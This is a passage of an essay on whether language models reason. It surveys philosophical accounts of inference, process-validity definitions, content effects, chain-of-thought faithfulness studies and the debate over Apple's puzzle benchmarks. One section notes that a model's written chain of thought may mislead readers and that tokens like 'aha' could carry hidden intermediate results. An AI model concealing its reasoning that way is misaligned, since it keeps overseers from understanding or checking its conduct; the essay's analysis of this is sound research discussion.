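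Some systems fail in odd ways even though they have contact with the world. Lappin's models were given the pictures that skewed their ratings of sentences, and Chacón Sartori's model was tuning a real compiler when it explained its choices badly. A missing connection to the world therefore can't fully explain either result. Robots provide a stricter test, since a gripper that closes beside the cup has failed however well the model describes cups. But a person with numb hands also drops cups, so the robot's failure may reflect poor control rather than a poor understanding of cups.

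Contact with the world therefore passes the prediction test when the task depends on the current state of a particular thing. A hospital that wants a robot to fetch the right medicine should check that the robot's states track the bottle when someone moves it. A requirement about the past alone, like the one that separates the AI therapist's patient Alex from Alex B., doesn't improve predictions of what the system will do. It can still matter for some purposes. For example, a court won't accept a lucky guess about the colour of a getaway car as eyewitness evidence, because a witness has to have seen the car. But that is a requirement for being a witness, and someone who never saw the car may understand the crime better than someone who did.

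## What must a process be like to count as reasoning?

Maya believes that all birds have feathers. When she learns that penguins are birds, she concludes that penguins have feathers. Almost everyone would call this reasoning. A language model given the same two premises will print the same conclusion, but whether it has reasoned depends on what has to happen between premises and conclusion. Definitions range from the loosest, which require little more than behaviour that looks like thinking a problem through, to the strictest, which require the reasoner to have a view about its own argument.

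### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Thoughts often follow one another by chance, so believing the premises and then the conclusion isn't enough for Maya to count as reasoning. Boghossian (2012) argues in *What is inference?* that causation isn't enough either. In an example he borrows from Alvin Plantinga, someone sees Aline, drops his coffee because he has seen her, and comes to believe that his shirt is stained. His belief about Aline helped cause his belief about the shirt, but he didn't infer one from the other.

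Boghossian argues that it wouldn't be enough to require a more direct causal route than the roundabout one in that example. He describes a habitual depressive who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes straight on to think about how much suffering there is in the world. The first thought directly causes the second, but the depressive isn't treating his fun as evidence of suffering.

Boghossian thinks reasoning also requires that the reasoner take the premises to support the conclusion, and draw the conclusion because of that. He calls this the taking condition. Maya meets it if she believes that penguins have feathers partly because she takes her other two beliefs to support this. She could be wrong that they support it, so bad reasoning still counts as reasoning.

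John Broome similarly holds that to reason is to "operate on the contents of your attitudes, following a rule", where attitudes include beliefs and intentions. Maya's rule might be the one that leads from "all A are B" and "C are A" to "C are B". According to Nes, in *Sense of Natural Meaning in Conscious Inference*, Broome also thinks that a reasoner has a thought to the effect that the premises imply the conclusion.

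The taking condition explains why a mathematician should mind when someone points out that an argument makes its conclusion only probable, while a scientist may not. Boghossian thinks the difference lies in how each of them took the premises to bear on the conclusion. The condition also explains why nobody could infer Fermat's Last Theorem from the axioms of arithmetic in one step. The theorem follows from the axioms, but an ordinary person can't see that without the proof.

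It would also be very odd for Maya to say, "Penguins are birds and all birds have feathers, so penguins have feathers, but those facts are no reason to think so." Philosophers call this oddness the inferential Moorean phenomenon. Boghossian counts it in favour of the taking condition. Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, treats it as a better starting point than the condition.

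These points show that people who reason usually have a view about whether their premises support their conclusion, but not that this view helps produce each conclusion. The mathematician might apply her standards only when someone challenges her, and Maya might not think about support until someone asks.

### Carroll's regress

In 1895 Lewis Carroll published a dialogue in which a tortoise accepts the two premises of a simple argument but asks Achilles why he must accept its conclusion. Achilles persuades him to accept a third premise, that if the first two are true then so is the conclusion, but the tortoise again asks why he must accept the conclusion.

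Maya faces the same trouble if her "taking" is just one more belief to reason from:

1. All birds have feathers.
2. Penguins are birds.
3. If (1) and (2) are true, penguins have feathers.

To infer the conclusion from these three beliefs, she would have to believe that all three support it. That fourth belief would require a fifth in the same way, and she would never finish.

Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, separates two versions of the problem. The first is how Maya comes to take the premises to support the conclusion. If she had to infer that they do, she would need an earlier inference, which would involve its own taking. Boghossian replies that in basic cases she doesn't infer it, because it simply strikes her as obvious. The second is how the taking leads her to the conclusion without a further inference. Boghossian compares her to a tennis player who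 intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left and a forehand if it comes to the right. This general intention controls the player's strokes directly, without any reasoning in between.

The tennis example stops the regress but creates a difficulty for the taking condition. If a general state can guide someone directly, then Maya's belief that all birds have feathers might lead her from "penguins are birds" to "penguins have feathers" without any taking. Wright (2012) concludes that philosophers should drop the condition. In *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, Smithies agrees without calling the condition incoherent, arguing that it can't account for all the knowledge we gain by inference and that we can understand inference without it.

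Boghossian would answer that without the taking condition, nothing distinguishes Maya from the depressive. Anyone who drops the condition has to find another difference.

### Children, animals and machines

A boy playing hide-and-seek sees his friend's bicycle against a tree. He thinks she wouldn't have left it there if she were hiding behind that tree, so she must be somewhere else. He seems to be reasoning, but he may not have the concept of one claim supporting another. Boghossian himself raised this worry in 2012, but by 2018 he thought that children do meet the condition. They use the word "so" early, and he guesses they grasp the idea of one thing following from another at about three or four, when they learn that things may not be as they appear.

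Quick inferences by adults raise a similar worry, since people seldom notice themselves taking one thing to support another. Boghossian replies that the taking can be tacit. Someone learning to unlock a phone follows the instructions consciously at first, and later follows them while thinking about something else. This reply makes the condition much easier to meet, but also harder to test. Siegel argues in *Inference without Reckoning* that people regularly draw inferences when they cannot become aware, even on reflection, of what they are responding to or why.

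The piping plover, a small shorebird, pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest. If it learns that a particular animal is harmless, it stops pretending when that animal approaches. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith calls this reasoning, because the bird combines what it sees with what it remembers. Boghossian disagrees, because he thinks a reasoner must be responsible for reasoning well or badly, and he doubts that a plover could have done otherwise. He excludes machines too, because we don't hold them responsible for their reasoning, though we might blame the people who built them.

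Boghossian's view is less of a verdict on AI than it sounds, because he openly stipulates which kind of inference he cares about, the kind that bears on how rational the thinker is. He allows that a functional account may describe what goes on in animals and machines. If he and an engineer stopped using the word "reasoning", they might find little to disagree about. Responsibility matters when we decide whether to criticise Maya for a careless argument, but much less when a pharmacist wants to know whether a program will catch a dangerous combination of drugs.

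### Bare inferential transitions

If Maya learned that some birds are bald, she would stop drawing her conclusion, whereas the depressive could agree that his fun has no bearing on the world's suffering and still have the gloomy thought next time. *Inferential Transitions* (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, 2017) uses this difference to explain inference without requiring consciousness or deliberate control. If you learned that bananas are really red, you would stop inferring that something is yellow from its being a banana. An association doesn't respond to reasons, and fades only when the two associated things turn up separately often enough.

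Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call the basic unit of inference a bare inferential transition, which is a step between thoughts with a sentence-like structure, made according to a logical rule built into the mind. A logical rule depends only on the form of the thoughts, so Maya's rule would work as well for trains as for penguins. Because the rule is part of how her mind works rather than one of her beliefs, it never becomes an extra premise, and Carroll's regress doesn't start. They reserve "rich inferential transitions" for steps that the thinker is also disposed to endorse, and this disposition is their functional substitute for explicit taking.

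Much of their evidence comes from unconscious reasoning. In one experiment, people saw a sentence of the form "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds. The second premise, p, then flashed up for 50 milliseconds between masking images, too briefly for them to notice, but they then processed the conclusion q more easily. When q flashed up instead, p didn't become easier to process, which is correct, since p doesn't follow. A mere association between p and q might have had an effect in both directions. Still, processing a sentence more easily falls well short of believing it.

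People who suffer to join a group tend to value it more. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum imagine that Marcus goes through a harsh hazing to join a fraternity, while Trevor joins a similar one without hazing. Marcus ends up liking his fraternity more than Trevor likes his. If association explained Marcus's attitude, the pain should have made him like the fraternity less. They suggest that he unconsciously reasons that he isn't stupid and that he would be stupid to endure all this for a bad fraternity, so the fraternity must be good. The effect disappears in people who think they are stupid, as it should if the reasoning depends on believing that one isn't.

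A fair amount of evidence supports the rule, but the sentence-like format is harder to justify. Logic students often draw a circle for penguins inside a circle for birds, put both inside a circle for things with feathers, and read off the conclusion that penguins have feathers. If Maya pictured these circles, she would reach her conclusion reliably, for a good reason, and by a method that works for trains too. It would be strange to say that she hadn't reasoned. A defender of the sentence-like format could reply that she still needs sentence-like thoughts to set up the picture and read it. Perhaps she does, but then the format matters because of what it lets her do, and another format might let her do the same.

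This affects whether language models count as reasoning. A transformer computes with long lists of numbers, and Millière and Buckner regard it as an open question whether these lists have the structure that a bare inferential transition needs.

### Procedures that ignore content

Nicholas Shea's distinction, as Millière and Buckner present it, is between computations that work only because of what their inputs are about and computations that apply the same procedure whatever the subject. A model that completes "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" may be doing the first kind. The distinction keeps the generality of logical rules without requiring a particular format. Shea also shares the worry that the taking condition demands too much, noting that an explicit belief that the premises support the conclusion seems overly intellectual and threatens a regress.

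A system could say that penguins have feathers because that claim was common in its training data. To rule this out, a tester can swap the familiar words for invented ones, as in "All blickets have dorms; zups are blickets; so zups have dorms." A system that relied on stored facts about penguins would fail, while one with a general procedure would do as well as before. The condition therefore passes the prediction test, because it lets us predict how a system will handle unfamiliar subjects.

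Transformers can learn such procedures with suitable training. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment by Wu and colleagues (2025), who trained one to follow chains of assignments in small computer programs. If a program sets *a* to 5, *b* to *a* and *c* to *b*, the network has to work out that *c* is 5. It first relied on shallow rules tied to particular content, then developed a mechanism that passes information from one position to another regardless of the variables and values involved. The researchers intervened on the network's internal activity and showed that it used this mechanism. A model trained on ordinary text may not do the same, because its training gives it many more chances to succeed by relying on familiar content.

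### A lower bound for animals

Cameron Buckner proposes a still more inclusive account, meant to set a lower bound on what counts as inference. As Millière and Buckner describe it, an animal can reason by using something like a mental map or model to judge how similar things are, guided by rules of thumb that suit its environment. It doesn't need sentences in its head or strictly logical rules. The plover probably qualifies, since it adjusts to each visitor based on experience.

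Maya might expect penguins to have feathers because she thinks of them as rather like ducks. This method gets feathers right, but it would also lead her to expect penguins to fly. Reasoning by similarity is general but not logical, so its mistakes differ from those of someone who applies logic badly.

To meet the lower bound, a language model would need procedures that respond to structure and carry over to new cases, instead of only triggering memorised responses. Block's look-up machine fails nearly the same condition, and the lower bound excludes little else that anyone wants to count as reasoning. The bound's weakness is that "similar" is a broad term. A spam filter sorts new messages by their similarity to old ones, but few people would say it reasons about them. Anyone who uses the lower bound therefore has to say how flexible the use of similarity must be.

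### Process validity

Computer scientists usually want a definition that they can check against a program. Lawrence and Maasch (2026), in *Reasoning is a Learnable Rule-Based Process*, offer one for AI. In *What is AI Reasoning?*, a short summary, they write the reasoner's state at step $t$ as

$$S_t = \langle B_t, E_t, R_t \rangle,$$

where $B_t$ stands for its beliefs, $E_t$ for evidence from outside and $R_t$ for its rules. At each step some new evidence may arrive. One rule then updates the beliefs and another updates the rules themselves:

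$$B_t = r^L(B_{t-1}, E_t), \qquad R_t = r^M(R_{t-1}, B_t, E_t).$$

Suppose Maya's initial beliefs $B_0$ are the two premises, and $R_0$ contains the rule that leads from "all A are B" and "C are A" to "C are B". She gets no new evidence. She applies the rule, so $B_1$ also contains "penguins have feathers", and her rules don't change.

A step is valid if the reasoner reaches it by applying one of its existing rules to the contents of its state. The preprint *Beyond Reasoning Zombies* (2025) adds that the application must be exact: "not partially, not approximately, not sometimes". A system whose steps fall short of this isn't reasoning, though it may usefully imitate reasoning. A valid step is also sound if the beliefs, evidence and rules behind it are true. If Maya believed that all birds can fly, her conclusion that penguins can fly would be valid but unsound.

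Lawrence and Maasch call a system that behaves like a reasoner but lacks valid internal steps a "reasoning zombie". They think a perfect zombie, which would match a true reasoner in every circumstance, is purely theoretical, but that imperfect ones already exist. They don't try to settle whether today's reasoning models are reasoning zombies.

How a system chooses its rules makes no difference to validity. A system that picked them at random would still be reasoning, though to no purpose. The definition therefore covers a language model that proposes proof steps to a checking program such as Lean, even if the model guesses every step. The model chooses the rules, and Lean applies them, accepting only the steps that follow.

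The definition works less well for people. Suppose Maya adds up a restaurant bill and forgets to carry a 1. By this definition, she wasn't reasoning at that step, because she didn't apply the rule of addition exactly. Most of us would say she reasoned and made a mistake. If "not sometimes" means that a rule must never fail, then a person who occasionally forgets to carry never applies the rule at all. Lawrence and Maasch say they make no claims about natural intelligences, so this doesn't directly refute them. But they define a "reasoning task" as one that would require an average person to reason when it is new. This assumes that people reason, and people make plenty of mistakes when they do.

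It can also be unclear which rules a system has. Maya forgot to carry, but one could also describe her as exactly following the odd rule "add the columns but drop the second carry". If any such description is allowed, almost everything counts as a reasoner.

Their own appendix shows how far this can go. It treats a simple next-word predictor as a valid reasoner. The predictor looks only at the previous word and counts what usually came next in its training text:

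$$P(w_t \mid w_{t-1}) = \frac{C(w_{t-1}\, w_t)}{C(w_{t-1})}.$$

The predictor chooses each word using only the word before it. If "have" occurred 100 times and "feathers" followed it 30 times, more often than any other word, the predictor gives "feathers" a probability of 0.3 and prints it. It therefore completes both "Penguins are birds, so penguins have" and "Snakes are reptiles, so snakes have" with "feathers". Only the first completion is correct, but both steps are valid because the predictor applied its counting rule exactly.

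Lawrence and Maasch accept this kind of result, saying that a program that answers "4" to every question also meets the definition, and that meeting it isn't necessarily meaningful in itself. The falsehood about snakes is a failure of soundness, and a user who wants facts should demand further rules. This position is consistent, but it means that the same language model can be a reasoner or a zombie, depending on which rules we say it follows. It exactly follows the rules for multiplying numbers and picking the most likely token, but it may not exactly follow the rule about A, B and C.

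Lawrence and Maasch partly fix this with a checklist that has researchers state the rules and show that each new belief comes from applying those rules exactly. Process validity is then a good standard for a specific claim, such as "this program applies the rules of tax law without exception". It is less convincing as a definition of reasoning in general, because it includes the program that always answers "4" and excludes Maya's attempt at addition.

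Some engineers think that rules are a dead end, because systems that learn from large amounts of data have beaten those that people programmed by hand. Lawrence and Maasch reply that a system can learn its rules, so nobody has to write them in advance. This seems right, and the network that learned to track variables is a good example.

Other engineers say that if a system scores well enough, its inner process doesn't matter. Lawrence and Maasch concede that this is sometimes true, but answer that tests cover a limited number of cases, which is a serious problem for rare events, deliberate attacks and medical decisions. They go too far when they add that any field that needs correct answers will need guarantees of validity. Soundness includes validity by their definition, but an answer can be correct without being sound. For example, a doctor who recognises measles at a glance may be right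 every time without applying any rule exactly.

### People and models both judge by content

If reasoning had to ignore content altogether, people would often fail to reason. Psychologists have shown this with arguments that vary separately in whether they are valid and whether their conclusions are believable. In well-known experiments that Jonathan Evans and colleagues published in 1983, people accepted the four kinds of argument at very different rates:

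| Kind of argument | An example with birds | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | All birds have feathers; penguins are birds; so penguins have feathers | 89% |
| Valid, unbelievable | All birds can fly; penguins are birds; so penguins can fly | 56% |
| Invalid, believable | All birds have feathers; penguins have feathers; so penguins are birds | 71% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | All birds have feathers; velociraptors had feathers; so velociraptors were birds | 10% |

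On average, people accepted valid conclusions 32 percentage points more often than invalid ones, and believable conclusions 47 points more often than unbelievable ones. So logic affected their judgments, but prior belief affected them more. Psychologists call this influence of belief a content effect.

Another example is the Wason selection task, in which people decide which cards to turn over to check a rule. Suppose the cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right cards are E and 7, but few people choose both. They do much better when the cards describe drinkers and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be an adult, although the logic is the same.

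Millière and Buckner report that Lampinen and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in language models. On syllogisms, the selection task and simple judgments about what follows from a sentence, the models were more accurate when the logical answer was also believable. They were also less confident on the problems that took people longer. Researchers later found a circuit for syllogisms that a model's knowledge of the world can override, which suggests how this pattern can arise. The models in the 2024 study are now old, so the size of the effect may well be different in newer ones.

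By the parity test, content effects are therefore a poor reason to deny that models reason, unless one also denies that people do. But a shared bias doesn't show that people and models share a process. Two students can give the same wrong answer because one misremembered a formula and the other copied from a neighbour.

Content effects do not always appear in people either. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe an experiment in which people read simple arguments of the form "if p then q; p; so q" and judged either whether the conclusion followed or whether it was believable. When a valid argument led to an unbelievable conclusion, such as that a feather is heavy, the conflict hardly affected their judgments of logic, but it made their judgments of believability slower and less accurate. Simple arguments may be easy enough for the general procedure to determine the answer, while belief has more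 influence on harder ones. This fits Shea's distinction well, because the same mind can run both kinds of computation and either one can decide the answer. It is therefore more useful to ask how much of a system's performance remains when the content changes than whether the system is a reasoner.

### Is simulated reasoning reasoning?

Some recent definitions require less than a general rule. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines reasoning, for testing purposes, as adaptive multi-step computation, and recommends judging the steps as well as the answer. In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) go further and argue that reasoning can be purely behavioural.

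Kempt and Lavie describe reasoning as an ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity. Reasoning models learned to imitate how people think aloud, which enabled them to build on their own text, notice errors and try another approach. Kempt and Lavie conclude that this imitation is itself a form of reasoning, although the models don't understand what they are doing in any demanding sense.

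They support this by comparing models with people. Children learn to reason partly by copying others, and adults often use a method without understanding why it works. Most people can do long division, for example, but few could explain why the steps give the right answer. Kempt and Lavie also point out that critics tend to compare models with outstanding thinkers, even though most people don't reason like Aristotle most of the time.

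They concede that the models' reasoning is brittle, because the models lack common sense and a connection to the world, and that one wrong step can spoil everything after it. They regard intentions and understanding as optional for some reasoning, "although certainly useful". They claim only that simulated reasoning is one of the things people do when they reason.

The argument succeeds against the claim that imitated reasoning can't be real reasoning. A child who learns long division by copying her teacher really does divide. What she can do is a separate question from how she learned to do it, and the same is true of a model that learned from human solutions.

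It doesn't show that behaviour alone is enough. Block's look-up machine could print "Penguins are birds, and all birds have feathers, so penguins have feathers" without any step contributing to the next. Kempt and Lavie could exclude this machine, because they require the system to solve the problem by its own intellectual capacity. But that is a condition on the process, so the reasoning they describe isn't purely behavioural. Their best evidence, that the models gain information from what they have already written, is also about process.

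They also mention experiments in which a model did as well when meaningless filler replaced its written steps, though it failed when it had neither. In those cases, the model benefited from the extra computation rather than from imitating human thinking. To find out which is happening in the penguin example, a researcher could change a line in the middle of the model's chain of thought to "all birds have scales". If the model then concludes that penguins have scales, the written premise affected its answer. If it still answers "feathers", it may have detected the error, or it may never have been using that line.

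## Do today's reasoning models reason?

Researchers have altered chains of thought and found that the text often mattered less than one would expect. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes the main experiments. In 2024, a team at New York University found that strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. In 2025, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. A model the group trained only on correct steps still sometimes wrote invalid ones before reaching a correct solution.

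Another 2025 study, from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that between 30% and 60% of the steps written by leading open-source reasoning models had "minimal causal impact" on their answers to benchmark maths questions. Removing half of them barely hurt performance.

None of this counts against the models on an output definition of reasoning, because their answers stayed correct. It is a problem for the view that a model's reasoning consists of the steps it writes. On that view, reasoning with an invalid step lacks process validity, and a correct answer after that step must be due to luck or to something other than the written steps.

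The 30% to 60% figure should be interpreted cautiously, though, because a step can have almost no effect on the answer and still be reasoning. Suppose Maya adds up a restaurant bill twice, to check the total. She does arithmetic both times, even though she would have given the same total if she had skipped either sum.

Kambhampati's experiment has a different limitation. Millière and Buckner report that in work of this kind, models learned from invalid or nonsensical steps and sometimes performed better as a result. This training may teach a model to use the text for something other than its meaning, such as extra time to compute. A model that learned from sensible steps might still rely on their meaning.

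Outsiders can't easily check this on the strongest models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw chains of thought. The researchers Quanta interviewed all acknowledged that negative findings, especially those about smaller open models, may not apply to the latest products.

### Can a model reason if its text is misleading?

Some critics conclude that a model didn't reason because its text doesn't show how it got its answer. This assumes that a system that reasons will write down how it did so, and people often don't. A mathematician may find a theorem by playing with examples, then present it in a lecture as a tidy deduction from definitions. She reasoned her way to the theorem, even though her lecture doesn't show how.

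Models can also take steps that they don't write down, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it went from Dallas to Texas to Austin inside the network. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates how long a task frontier models can complete without a chain of thought, cites Ryan Greenblatt's finding that recent models can link two or three facts without writing out the steps.

A model can do only so much this way, because a single pass allows a limited number of sequential steps. Results from the top layer can get back to the bottom only through the token that the program picks and feeds in again. If every token is a dot, no intermediate results can be passed back. Dots therefore let the network compute more in parallel, but they don't add sequential steps. On longer problems, the written tokens have to carry results forward.

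The words in a chain of thought don't have to express intermediate results in plain English. A model could in principle use the word "aha" to store a number. So a chain of thought can be necessary for the answer and still mislead readers.

A sensible-looking chain of thought isn't good evidence of reasoning. Interconnects' *The rise of reasoning machines* (2025) points out that a tiny program can produce text that looks like one, and says the evidence for reasoning is that models use chains of thought to solve real tasks. It defines reasoning as "the process of drawing conclusions by generating inferences from observations". This definition is broad enough to include people and machines, but it doesn't specify what counts as an inference, which is most of what philosophers disagree about.

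Unfaithful text does matter for the taking condition. Our only reason to think that a model takes its premises to support its conclusion might be that it writes "so" and "therefore". If we then learn that these words may not reflect how it reached the conclusion, we lose that reason, but we haven't shown that the model fails the condition.

### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise in small steps. They wrote simulators to check every move, ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size, and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

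| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution | Where reasoning models broke down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of *n* disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | $2^n - 1$ moves | 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers along a row with one empty space | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
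| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents across, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless their own agent is there | 11 moves for 3 pairs | 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Depends on the pattern | 30 blocks for DeepSeek-R1 |

On the easiest puzzles, ordinary language models matched or outperformed reasoning models and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both kinds fell to nearly zero.

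As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models began to write less, although most had plenty of tokens left. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but made a mistake before move 50 with 12. For the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, the team also put a full solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, but they still failed at about the same sizes.

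Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models lack generalisable reasoning beyond certain levels of complexity. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, similarly takes the results to show that reasoning models don't reason reliably beyond the cases their training covered. Both claims concern how far an ability extends, so they bear on capacity definitions. The failure to follow a supplied method also bears on process validity, because a model that follows a rule for 40 moves and then breaks it hasn't applied the rule exactly.

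The experiment has no human comparison, which the parity test requires. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, says that humans who master the Tower of Hanoi develop more robust solutions. That is plausible for someone moving disks on a table, but it is less clear that the same person could type out 255 moves without a mistake. Few would say that someone who made a mistake on move 200 had never been reasoning.

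### Were the puzzles fair?

Alex Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) was a widely shared reply, and he credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Marcus calls it error-ridden and says it was literally a joke, but one of its objections was correct. Apple kept the boat in River Crossing at three seats while adding more pairs, and the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that size. Models were marked wrong for not solving these versions.

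Apple's team later dropped those cases but said their conclusion didn't depend on them, because the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, where a solution exists.

Lawsen's objection about output limits is weaker. At about 10 tokens a move, the full solution for 10 disks takes some 10,000 tokens, and Lawsen calculates that a 64,000-token limit would allow 12 or 13 disks. The models failed well before that. Lawsen therefore suggests that they choose to stop early, and quotes one model's statement that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This may explain some short answers, but it doesn't explain wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255.

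Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 10 trials for each puzzle size. They asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time to keep each answer short. The model still had trouble at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and often moved disks back and forth endlessly.

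On River Crossing, the team used only solvable puzzles, and the results were very different from Apple's. The model could solve the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat, but it struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat. The larger puzzle is easier because one pair can row each of the others across in turn and come back for the next, while the smaller ones require searching through possible moves.

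Lawsen also asked models to write a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. The models nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen concedes that there were too few trials for a proper statistical test. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs were probably in the training data, and compare the models to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration. Reciting a famous program is indeed poor evidence of reasoning. But their own test can underrate reasoning, because it scores a model that knows the rule and miscopies a move no higher than one that never knew the rule. In everyday use, "reasoning" refers more to knowing a method than to carrying it out by hand for hundreds of moves.

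### Small slips can look like a collapse

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles. Their central hypothesis was that accuracy should fall gradually if a model is using genuine algorithmic reasoning and abruptly if it is matching patterns. They found abrupt drops.

But their own paper contains a formula that undermines the hypothesis. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, and the moves are independent, its chance of solving a Tower of Hanoi with $n$ disks is

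$$P_{\text{success}} \approx p^{\,2^n - 1}.$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.999, so the model makes an average of one mistake in a thousand moves. It would solve 97% of puzzles with five disks, 77% with eight, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. A graph of its scores would show something like a collapse, even though the model uses the same method throughout.

A constant error rate can't be the whole story, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong earlier with 12 disks than with 10. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that it fits the data badly. They propose that small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer picks out relevant tokens, build up along the text until one of them tips the model into a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate $r$ and the number $q$ of directions in which the model can plausibly go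 wrong. When $q$ is 2 it simplifies to

$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)},$$

where $c$ is the length of the task. With $r = 0.0001$, accuracy falls from 98% at length 50 to 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, such as reversing a list, with three models and about 200,000 prompts. It usually fitted well, though it failed completely in one case. A good fit shows that errors can accumulate this way without any change of method, but it doesn't show which method the model uses. Raju and Netrapalli also found some signs that models use inconsistent procedures for arithmetic.

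In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) examined the errors themselves. They gave models the strategy for Checker Jumping and asked for one move at a time, along with the resulting board. The models got most steps right almost every time but repeatedly failed on a few. With 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 on a low effort setting got its hardest step right only half the time. The usual mistake was miscounting a long run of identical letters when copying out the board, for example by adding an extra blue checker.

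That is a failure of exact computation, so it violates process validity. It is weak evidence against an ability to plan, because the model often knew which move to make. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers, as the disks in the Tower of Hanoi are already numbered, but they leave that test to others. If numbering removed the errors, this would be a clear case of an irrelevant obstacle hiding an ability. They also found that models did much better when allowed to look several moves ahead and compare overlapping predictions. With 13 checkers of each colour, o4-mini's success rate rose from zero to 76%.

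### Do newer models still fail?

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta that Apple's results were wrong. He blamed a quirk in how developers had trained the older models, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards, which his company sells, "do not suffer from this issue". He added that it would be interesting to revisit the results. If the older models' training was at fault, Apple was right about the models it tested and wrong only to suspect a fundamental barrier.

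Nobody seems to have published a rerun of Apple's puzzles on GPT-5.5 or any later model. The newest OpenAI model in the study by Utsho and colleagues was GPT-5 Pro, which solved about 80% of the puzzles but failed the Tower of Hanoi at the fourth difficulty level.

The closest evidence on current models concerns different puzzles. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 attempted 200 puzzles from each of three sets and solved none. In October, the researchers tested newer models on 50 puzzles of each of three kinds. GPT-6 Astra solved 68% of the extreme Sudokus and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54%. Both solved all of the hard "Snowflake" puzzles and 26% of the hard mazes.

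Language models were solving such puzzles within six months of the April scores, so those scores didn't establish a lasting limit. The October failures also need careful interpretation, because Claude Opus 5.5 ran out of output tokens on 14 of the 23 Sudokus it didn't solve. Lawsen's objection about output limits explained little of Apple's data, but it may explain a good part of these failures.

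Interconnects draws the more general lesson from the Apple dispute that individual failures can't prove a model lacks an ability. This is right if the question is whether a model ever reasons, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to rely on the model, because an ability that disappears on slightly longer problems may be no use to them.

### The mathematics of 2026

In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question about how many pairs of points, among a given number in the plane, can be exactly one unit apart. When Quanta asked Bubeck whether the proof had used anything beyond the model's chain of thought, such as the proof checker Lean, he replied that humans don't use Lean when they reason. OpenAI released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model, but not the raw chain of thought.

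In October, OpenAI released a much larger batch of 722 manuscripts, which contained solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, most of them from a single prompt. About 45% of the papers came with code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

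*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published in December by a writer called djbinder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in six months, during the wave of AI results, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This suggests that AI is not mainly good at finding counterexamples, where a machine can simply try many candidates.

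The models cannot have produced these results just by repeating memorised answers, because nobody had the answers, or by guessing blindly. If a proof takes 50 steps and there are 10 plausible options at each, choosing steps at random has one chance in $10^{50}$ of producing a particular proof. The model must be choosing its steps far better than that, whether or not its chain of thought accurately describes how.

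By a capacity definition, a system that settles open questions across many areas of mathematics can reason about mathematics. It probably also meets Buckner's lower bound, since it would need procedures that carry over to new cases. Process validity is harder to judge. Every line of a proof that Lean accepts follows by a rule, but the model may have discarded many invalid attempts before finding it. The taking condition also remains open, because we can't tell from a correct proof whether the model took the premises to support the conclusion.

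The results are weaker evidence of reliability. The model made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9%. That rate is remarkable for open problems, but it doesn't measure how often the model is right when it claims a solution. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. That is a low rate, but it includes only the errors found by then.

### Can "approximate retrieval" explain this?

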